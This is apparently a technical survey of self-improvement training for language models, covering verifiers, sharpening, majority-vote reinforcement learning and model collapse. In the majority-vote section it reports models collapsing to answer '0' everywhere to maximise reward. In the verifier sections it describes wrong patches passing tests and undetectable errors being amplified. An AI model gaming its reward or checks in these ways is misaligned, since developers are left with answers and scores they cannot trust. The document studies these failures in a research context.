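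Suppose the starting model gets through a block of 10 steps correctly half the time. It then solves a 100-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a 200-step problem about once in a million. The curriculum avoids this exponential cost by working on one block at a time:

1. Cut the long problem into blocks.
2. Guess the state at the end of the first block until the verifier accepts a guess, and use that state as the start of the second block. Continue in this way to the end.
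3. Train models on the blocks, with more weight on those that earlier models get wrong, and combine the models by vote.
4. Apply the combined model to one block after another to solve the whole problem.

The number of verifier calls now grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The starting model needs a reasonable chance of solving a block, but its chance of solving the full problem no longer matters.

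Errors still add up along the chain. If a problem has 10 blocks and the model is wrong on 2.5% of blocks, it can be wrong on up to 25% of whole problems. Step 3 therefore has to make the block model very accurate before step 4. Further boosting on whole problems then reduces the remaining error.

The verifier in this theorem can check the state after any number of steps, whereas an answer key for word problems usually contains only the final answers. A running program allows such intermediate checks, since a developer can inspect its variables at any point. Most written reasoning cannot be divided into blocks as cleanly, because later steps may depend on anything earlier in the text.

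### Problems that the model proposes

A model can also write its own questions, as long as something else supplies the answers. In Schröder's experiment, the model wrote short Lua programs and predicted four times what each would print. If at least one prediction was wrong, Schröder added the program to the training set with the interpreter's output as the answer. In each round, he trained the original model again on the whole set, and the resulting model wrote the next programs.

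| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in the training set | 0 | 300 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Accuracy on a fresh exam | 8.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

Unlike in filtered fine-tuning, the model here learns from the interpreter's answer even if all four of its own predictions were wrong, so a question with an acceptance rate of zero still contributes. In Schröder's earlier experiments, rewarding the model for its own correct attempts did not improve exam results.

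The selection rule favours difficult programs but does not ensure that they are useful for learning. A program that the model predicts correctly 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of entering the set, and nearly every program that is far too hard enters it. The rule also does not make each round harder than the last. The share of proposed programs that qualified fell from 84–93% in the first round to 47–54% in the third.

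Most of the improvement came from the growing training set, since training once on 2,100 programs proposed by the original model worked nearly as well. The trained models answered without written reasoning. The original model scored at least 47.3% on the same exam when it could reason first, so the experiment improved the model's answers without reasoning but did not take it beyond what it could already work out.

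## Loops in which the model verifies itself

When a language model checks its own solutions, there is no interpreter or answer key to reject mistakes the model makes consistently. Confirmation bias should therefore do the most damage in these loops, yet they often raise accuracy, at least at first. Whether accuracy rises depends on how the model's confidence relates to correctness, and the theories differ in how much they assume about this relationship.

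### Sharpening towards the model's favourite response

Sharpening moves a model's probability onto the responses it already scores highest. In Huang and colleagues' simplest version, the score is the log-probability that the base model $\pi_0$ gives to a whole response. The fine-tuning method has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ questions, sample $N$ responses from the base model.
2. Keep the response to which the base model gives the highest probability.
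3. Fine-tune on the kept responses.

As $N$ grows, the kept response is more likely to be the original model's most probable response, $a^\star(q)=\arg\max_a\pi_0(a\mid q)$. Training then lets the model produce in one attempt what previously took $N$ attempts and a comparison. The trained model counts as sharpened if it gives $a^\star(q)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. If that probability is above one half, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token each time, will return $a^\star(q)$.

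The cost depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(a^\star(q)\mid q)}\right].$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how easily the model samples the response it ranks highest, whereas solution coverage concerns correct solutions. If the top-ranked response has a probability of 1% on every question, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100.

Suppose that one of the $|\Pi|$ possible fine-tuned models matches the best-of-$N$ responses exactly. With $N=N^\star\log(2/\delta)$, the share of questions on which the model remains unsharpened is, with probability at least $1-\rho$, at most a constant times

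$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\,n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^\star}.$$

The first term comes from learning on a finite set of questions, and the second from questions on which the favourite never turns up among the samples. To bring the total below $\varepsilon$, the method needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

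Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some classes of models, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs at least about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,(1+\log(C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon))}$$

samples. The two bounds agree up to logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$, so no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case if it draws the same number of samples for every question. Drawing more samples only where they are needed reduces $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid the dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$ for some model classes, provided that the favourite is clearly more probable than the runner-up.

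### When the favourite is wrong

Neither bound involves the correct answer. The theorem guarantees that the model converges to its favourite response, whatever that response is.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Best-of-$N$ picks the first answer if it appears among the $N$ samples, which has probability $1-0.6^N$. It picks the second if the second appears and the first doesn't, which has probability $0.6^N-0.25^N$. The table shows the accuracy of the kept response, which is also the accuracy of a student that imitates it perfectly.

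| Samples per question | Correct answer starts at 40% | Correct answer starts at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 64% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

A difference of five percentage points at the start determines whether accuracy ends at 100% or 0%. The model's probabilities are the same in both columns, so it cannot compute from them which case it is in.

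Average accuracy can rise even as the model stops producing correct answers to many questions, however often it is sampled. If half of the questions are of the first kind and half of the second, sharpening raises accuracy from 37.5% to 50%, but the share of questions for which eight samples include a correct answer falls from about 98% to 50%. With these probabilities, average accuracy improves whenever the model's favourite answer is right on more than about 37% of questions.

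The most probable text may also end in a different answer from the most common one. Suppose the correct answer has a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over 100 ways of writing the solution, while a wrong answer has 40%, spread evenly over ten. Each correct text then has a probability of 0.6% and each wrong one 4%, so the most probable text is wrong. Huang and colleagues found a related problem when testing the older model GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Selection by probability favoured short responses with less reasoning, and accuracy dropped as $N$ grew. Majority voting avoids this by counting together all the texts that end in the same answer, and it generally helped more in their tests.

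Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they examined. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the best of 50 responses raised its accuracy, relative to greedy decoding, by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

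### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge its solutions by reading them again, which may reveal mistakes that their probabilities do not. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much information such judgements contain. If $J$ is average accuracy, $f$ the model that writes the solutions and $g$ the model that checks them, the generation-verification gap is

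$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f\text{ filtered or reweighted by }g\big)-J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose the model solves a question 40% of the time, and accepts 70% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Correct solutions make up $0.28/(0.28+0.24)\approx54\%$ of those accepted, a gap of 14 percentage points over the original 40%. If the model accepts 60% of its correct solutions and 80% of its wrong ones, the share is 33%, and the gap is negative. Fine-tuning raises accuracy by at least the gap minus any loss from the student's imperfect imitation of the accepted solutions.

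Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the first example, it is 14 points out of 60, or 23%. They tested base models from several families. Each model wrote 128 solutions per question and checked each solution once. When the models reasoned before scoring a solution from 1 to 10, the relative gap on school mathematics rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because stronger models have fewer errors left to remove. The smallest models had little or no gap with most methods of checking.

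The size of the gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, but its gap was below 0.3 points, and none of the smaller models reached one point. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the same large model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, so filtering roughly tripled its accuracy. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on sudoku. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less computation than solving one, but it can still be too hard for a particular model.

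Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed with further training. Song and colleagues' average gap on trivia may have been close to zero because most of their questions concerned facts that a model had learned either well or hardly at all. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both, so a self-check would not filter out the old one.

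### What happens over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues ran several rounds on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the gap because some of the gain came from learning to write answers in the required format, not from better reasoning.

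Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to produce at least one correct solution in a few samples, but less likely to produce one in many samples. Sharpening has the same effect when the answer the model favours is wrong on some questions. Song and colleagues likewise suggest that the model could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, described this levelling off with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary responses, measured as their negative log-probability, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the responses that survive its own selection. Lower values count as better. The gap between them, $G=U_s-U_v$, drives both down:

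$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha\,(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta\,(kG-b),\qquad \alpha>\beta .$$

Because the solver improves faster than the verifier, the gap closes exponentially until it reaches $b/k$, where improvement stops. The solver's final uncertainty is

$$U_{s,\infty}=\frac{\alpha U_{v,0}-\beta U_{s,0}+\alpha b/k}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

With starting uncertainties of 50 for the solver and 40 for the verifier, $\alpha=2\beta$ and $b/k=2$, the solver ends at 34 and the verifier at 32. Oddly, if the solver starts at 52 instead, with everything else unchanged, the formula puts its final uncertainty at 32, lower than when it started at 50. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger gap drives more improvement, but that holds only if the other constants stay the same.

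Exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation across ten passes of training in the settings shown for Phi-4-mini. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% in competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% in school mathematics. But the good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, since many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. The predicted limit also concerns uncertainty rather than accuracy, so a model that grew more certain of wrong answers would follow the same equations.

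### Training on the majority vote

Majority voting gives a self-verified loop a simple reward. For each question, the model samples several solutions, treats the most common final answer as correct and receives a reward of 1 for every solution that agrees with it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in its Proposition 1 that, for a single question, training on this reward makes the probability of the model's most likely answer converge to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

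Results over many questions can be much better than this suggests. Zuo and colleagues' TTRL (2025) applies majority-vote reinforcement learning to the test questions, without their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL raised the share of competition problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the average single attempt was more accurate than the original majority vote. Training the model to give its original most common answer to each question more often could not have achieved this, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

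In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with 32 solutions per question and tested it on new competition problems. On two of three training sets, majority-vote training matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose to about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, peaking after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsing. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

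The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that answers "0" to everything makes every vote unanimous and earns 1 for every solution, while a model that tries to solve hard problems will sometimes give different answers to the same problem. The collapse is worse than the three-answer example because the model abandons even correct answers that it originally favoured. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder stage of the same failure, in which a model reasoned correctly to the end and then gave "0" as its final answer.

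Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took all the majority votes from the original model and kept them fixed. Always answering "0" then earns nothing on most questions, and training remained stable with about the same accuracy.
- They trained on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities. This needs no true answers, and the model kept improving over three passes, to a level comparable with training on true answers to the full set.

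*Co-rewarding* also uses agreement across rephrased versions of a question, much as a student model trained for consistency learns from neighbouring examples. It outperformed ordinary majority voting even when majority voting also trained on the rephrased questions.

Later work found that collapse is common. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable over long training only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Models that collapsed later also gained more from reinforcement learning with true answers, so He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model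 collapses as a test of its potential that takes little compute.

Very small training sets were an exception and did not cause collapse even when every initial majority vote was wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on 30 test problems. They suggest that the model's sampled answers to each problem soon all agree, after which the reward no longer changes the model. With thousands of fresh questions, giving them all the same answer becomes the easier way to reach agreement.

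### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain the early gains by looking at a whole batch of questions. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one also changes its answers to the others. In their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output at typical batch sizes. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and its effect on the rest depends on whether other wrong labels change the parameters in the same direction.

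Let a share $\varepsilon$ of $B$ questions have a wrong majority. Let $\rho_e$ measure how closely the errors in their gradients align with each other, and $\rho_g$ how closely the gradients from true answers align. If the two kinds of gradient have similar lengths, the size $R$ of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from true answers, satisfies

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

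When $\varepsilon=20\%$ and $\rho_g=0.02$ and the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e=0$), $R$ is 0.18 with 256 questions and 0.03 with 10,000. If the errors instead align as closely as the true signal does ($\rho_e=0.02$), $R$ is 0.26 with 256 questions and still 0.20 with 10,000.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients from true answers aligned about 30 to 60 times as closely as gradients from majority-vote errors, which were no more aligned than those from random rewards. The majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of the 76 questions in the first batch whose majority answer was wrong. A comparison on a smaller model tested the effect of the pattern of errors separately from their number. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on length, which rewarded short wrong solutions and penalised long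 correct ones, reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction from about 1 to 0.29. When this rule flipped 31% of the labels, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

This fits the expansion argument for classifiers, in which correct neighbours outnumber and correct scattered mistakes, but a closed group of mistakes remains. A model that subtracts whenever it reads "less than" makes the same error on many questions, so its wrong votes would probably accumulate. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test this.

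The gains also transferred to new problems. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a held-out test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. True answers remained better, as the results for all 500 test problems show:

| After 20 steps | Gain in average single-attempt accuracy | Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers |
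|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
| Majority-vote labels | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement from voting therefore came from making single attempts agree with answers the model already favoured. The errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so small errors may also accumulate. The training runs were short and used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from the frozen base model produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did. Shafayat and colleagues had found fixed labels about as good as fresh ones, so fixed labels may make training somewhat slower but more stable.

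### Guarantees for self-rewarding models

A more optimistic theory comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their model uses its own log-probability as the reward and updates it every round. They define a condition number $\kappa_t$, which is $C_{\text{cov}}$ computed for the model at round $t$. For a single round, they prove that on some problems any method leaves the model without a clear favourite on a share of questions of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$. Over $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of questions on which the favourite has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to logarithms, at most

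$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The influence of the starting model, $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

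In this theorem, a "poor" start means that the model is undecided between answers. A model that is confidently wrong satisfies the assumptions especially well. If the model gives three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, $\kappa_0$ is 2.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.13. If it instead gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, $\kappa_0$ is 1.1 and $\gamma$ is 2.2, so the bound is more than 16 times lower and guarantees faster convergence to the wrong answer.

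Further rounds also cannot make the correct answer the most probable one if it did not start that way. The ideal update in each round raises every probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which never changes the order of the answers. If the power is 2, probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% become 46%, 36% and 18% after one round, and 58%, 34% and 9% after two. If the second answer is correct, accuracy rises by half a point in the first round and then falls towards zero.

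Repetition also helps less than the formula suggests, because any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The constant $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first.

### Coherence optimisation

Qiu and colleagues make an assumption about the truth itself. Their theory scores a complete set of answers to many questions by its coherence, the log-probability of all the answers together:

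$$\log P(a_1\mid q_1)+\log P(a_2\mid q_2;\,q_1,a_1)+\log P(a_3\mid q_3;\,q_1,a_1,q_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

An answer scores well if it is predictable from the other answers. To search for a coherent set of answers, the model repeatedly picks a question and answers it again, given all its current answers to the other questions. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between models is an exact instance of coherence optimisation, and that simple repeated self-training approximates it.

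The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues combines coherence with a few true labels. Choosing the set of answers that best balances accuracy on the labelled questions against coherence gives a lower bound on accuracy for the rest. The bound is best when the probabilities used to measure coherence are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. A confidently wrong model violates this assumption because it gives the true set of answers a low probability.

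Suppose a model is given 100 questions containing "less than". It assigns a 60% probability to the phrase always meaning subtraction and 40% to the correct reading, and it uses the same reading for every question. The set of 100 wrong answers then has a probability of 60%, the set of 100 right answers 40%, and any mixture close to zero. Maximising coherence removes inconsistent answers and selects the set in which every answer is wrong.

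One true label can make Qiu and colleagues' objective favour the right set of answers over the more coherent wrong set. With one labelled question and a 5% chance of failure, the penalty for incoherence is about 1.90 for the wrong set and 2.05 for the right one. But only the right set answers the labelled question correctly, so its training accuracy is higher by 1, which outweighs the 0.15 difference in penalties. Without labels, the theorem gives no guarantee, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone would lead to the same result.

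## Verifiers that make mistakes

Outside checks make mistakes too. A test suite can miss a bug, and a program that compares answers as text can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning count as correct here.

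*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the rewards used for reinforcement learning and collects measured error rates. On a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted 89.6% of correct answers and no wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems accepted 83.8% of the correct ones and 33.6% of the wrong ones. On 28.5% of a sample of software-repair tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed all the tests.

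### The odds rule

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $a$. Of all its sampled solutions, a share $a\cdot\text{TPR}$ are correct and accepted, and a share $(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}$ are wrong and accepted. A student that imitates the accepted solutions perfectly has a new accuracy $a'$ with

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'}=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Each round of filtered fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of a correct solution by TPR/FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the odds triple every round. A model that starts at 20% accuracy (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 43%, 69% and 87% over three rounds. If the two rates are equal, accuracy stays the same, and if the FPR is higher, accuracy falls. When the FPR is zero, the update is the same as with an error-free verifier, and accuracy reaches 100% in one round.

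Only the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions matters. Rates of 0.09 and 0.03 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.3, although the developer has to draw ten times as many samples to collect the same number of accepted solutions.

A low FPR can still let in mostly wrong solutions if the question is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of wrong solutions among the accepted ones, for a verifier that accepts every correct solution, as

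$$\frac{(1-a)\,\text{FPR}}{a+(1-a)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

With a false positive rate of 5%, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is about 5% when the model solves the question half the time, 49% when it solves it 5% of the time, and 83% when it solves it 1% of the time. Drawing more samples does not change this share, but it brings more hard questions into the training set. If the model never solves a question and the verifier accepts 1% of its wrong solutions, the chance that at least one wrong solution enters the training set is about 8% with eight samples and 47% with 64.

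The rule also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random on every attempt, but a fixed test suite always gives the same verdict on the same program. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted programs would write only programs that pass, so the second round would reject nothing and accuracy in the example would stay at 43%. Real models write new programs after each round, some of which fail, so they probably fall between the two cases.

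### The same boundary in reinforcement learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same boundary for group-normalised reinforcement learning, of which GRPO is the best-known version. In this method, the model samples a group of solutions to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. It then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

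A correct solution earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average of FPR. The difference, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, is known as Youden's index. If there is one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong solution, Rad and colleagues' equation for accuracy can be written as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{a}{1-a}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a(1-a),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Accuracy rises if $J$ is positive and falls if it is negative. Since $J$ is positive exactly when TPR/FPR is above 1, the boundary is the same as in filtered fine-tuning. As long as $J$ stays positive, the theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends. At $J=0.5$, for example, training takes about twice as many steps.

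To test this, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The last column gives the factor by which one ideal round of filtered fine-tuning would multiply the odds of solving a problem.

| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Accuracy after training | TPR/FPR |
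|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | Unlimited |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The direction of change matches the prediction. It is less clear whether noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. The limit on response length may also have contributed to the collapse at $J=-0.1$. Failing models may write longer responses, and the training software gives zero reward to any response over the limit, which would push $J$ down further.

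Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model. According to the same theory, accuracy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. This point depends on $J$, so noise slows learning and also lowers the final accuracy.

The two rows with $J=0.3$ show where the methods differ. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one is ideal for filtered fine-tuning, except that it requires more samples. For reinforcement learning, it is much worse than a perfect verifier, though slightly better than one that accepts 70% of wrong solutions.

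### Why averages mislead

Both rules use a single FPR for all wrong solutions. Real verifiers catch some kinds of mistake more reliably than others, and training changes how common each kind is.

Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to a question are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of these. Another 79% contain ordinary errors, and it accepts 10% of these. The remaining 1% contain an error that it always accepts. In an idealised calculation with unlimited samples, perfect imitation and fixed acceptance rates, each round of training multiplies each group's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

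| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Error that always passes | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1 | 66.9% | 29.4% | 3.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 93% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 0.0% | 29.1% | 100% |
| 29 | 48.5% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 100% |

Accuracy peaks at about 93% in round 3 and then falls, and the error that always passes becomes more common than the correct solutions after about 28 rounds. The average FPR starts at 11% but rises because filtering removes the errors that the verifier can catch and leaves mostly ones it accepts. After round 3, the average FPR is higher than the TPR of 90%, so $J$ has turned negative although the verifier has not changed. If the average FPR had stayed at 11%, the odds rule would give more than 99% accuracy after three rounds.

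*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same process in a system where a small model answers queries, a verifier checks the answers, and the accepted ones become training data. It defines the blind-spot rate as the share of the model's errors that the verifier accepts. The loop removes only the errors that the verifier can detect.

Accuracy would not decline after round 3 if the verifier accepted every correct solution. Correct solutions and the undetectable error would keep their original ratio of 20 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 95.2%. Auditing the data beforehand could easily miss the error, because a random sample of 100 solutions from the starting model has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

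### Model collapse

Without a verifier, repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that the signal fades, as it does in linear regression. Mixing in real data or keeping the data from earlier rounds can slow or prevent collapse. Verification can do more, because it also adds information the model lacks.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a single round in which a linear classifier with two classes trains on unlimited filtered labels. If the verifier keeps or drops each label independently, the student's accuracy depends on whether the teacher's error rate is below

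$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\text{FPR}/\text{TPR}}.$$

The student is always right if the teacher's error rate is below $p_\star$ and always wrong if it is above. At $p_\star$, half of the accepted labels are correct. If the verifier accepts correct labels at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.3, $p_\star$ is 75%, so a teacher that is right 20% of the time produces a student that is always wrong. The odds rule instead gives a student that is right 43% of the time. The results differ because Feng and colleagues' linear classifier cannot reproduce a mixture of right and wrong labels, so it follows the majority, whereas the odds rule assumes a student that copies the mixture exactly.

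They also trained transformers to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. The first model learned from 200,000 true examples and got 20.2% of its answers right to within 1%. New models trained on its unfiltered answers did worse, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. When the verifier accepted all correct answers and some of the wrong ones, the new models overtook the original at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to an FPR of about 54%. The theorem predicts such a turning point, but puts it at the original model's error rate of about 80%, which corresponds to an FPR of 25%.

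Another of their experiments suggests that a model that writes better summaries is not always a better verifier. Llama-2 improved when it was trained on the news summaries it had generated and assigned the highest probability. When a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected the summaries instead, the training worked about as well as with random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.

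### Convergence to the verifier's belief

Over many rounds, a verifier's mistakes can limit how much the model improves. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a verifier that has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier accepts a generated example only if its label is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. Each round, the model draws new examples, labels them with noise, and is refit to those that pass.

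Filtering reduces the random error in the model's coefficients but pulls them towards $\theta_c$. If each round has enough accepted examples, the distance to $\theta_c$ shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, so the model converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the end point.

Suppose the true coefficient is 1.0, the verifier's estimate is 1.1, and the model starts at 0.7. If each round halves the distance to 1.1, the model moves to 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.075. Its error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 to zero, then rises towards 0.1. The final model is still better than the first because the verifier's estimate was closer to the truth than the model's initial estimate. A verifier with an error larger than 0.3 would eventually have made the model worse.

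Yi and colleagues observed early gains in an image generator that started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, they trained it on the tenth of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the generator got much worse. The best verifier had been trained on all 60,000 images, so it supplied information the generator had never seen. With weaker verifiers, the gains levelled off early or reversed.

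The theory requires a single set of true coefficients and a particular choice of inputs. Written solutions have no obvious equivalent of either, so the theory is better treated as evidence that a pattern is possible than as a prediction for language models.

### Selection by preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider people who choose one of $K$ generated images, with a probability that increases with a reward $r(x)$. A new model then trains on the chosen images. As $K$ grows, each round approaches

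$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

The calculation with three kinds of solution follows the same formula if $e^{r(x)}$ is the chance that a solution passes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the highest-reward outputs among those it could already produce. In the example, these are the solutions with the error that always passes, because correct solutions pass only 90% of the time.

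Adding real data in every round prevents this complete takeover. If half of the training data always consists of correct solutions from outside the loop, an ideal student's accuracy cannot fall below 50%. Ferbach and colleagues also show a bias growing in an experiment with small photographs, in which they used a classifier's confidence to select generated images.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, assume the opposite combination, a perfect verifier and a poor outside source of answers. Their procedure repeats the following steps:

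1. Sample $k$ answers to each question from the current model, and keep a correct one if there is any.
2. Send the questions without a correct answer to the outside source, which needs to answer only a share $\beta$ of them correctly.
3. Add all the resulting answers to the training data, with a fixed total weight $w$ for those from the outside source, and train the next model.

The model reaches an accuracy of $1-\varepsilon$, with high probability, after

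$$T\ge\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2w}{\beta\varepsilon}+1$$

rounds. With $\beta=10\%$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $w=0.01$, this is 74 rounds. For 10,000 questions, the procedure needs about 180 samples per question in each round.

The result shows that a small amount of correct outside data can be enough if the developer directs it to the questions the model still fails. But the outside source must correctly answer a share $\beta$ of whichever questions remain, however hard they are, so if only one question is left, it must answer that one. The theorem also requires a student that fits its training data exactly. Amin and colleagues leave uncertain verifiers to future work.

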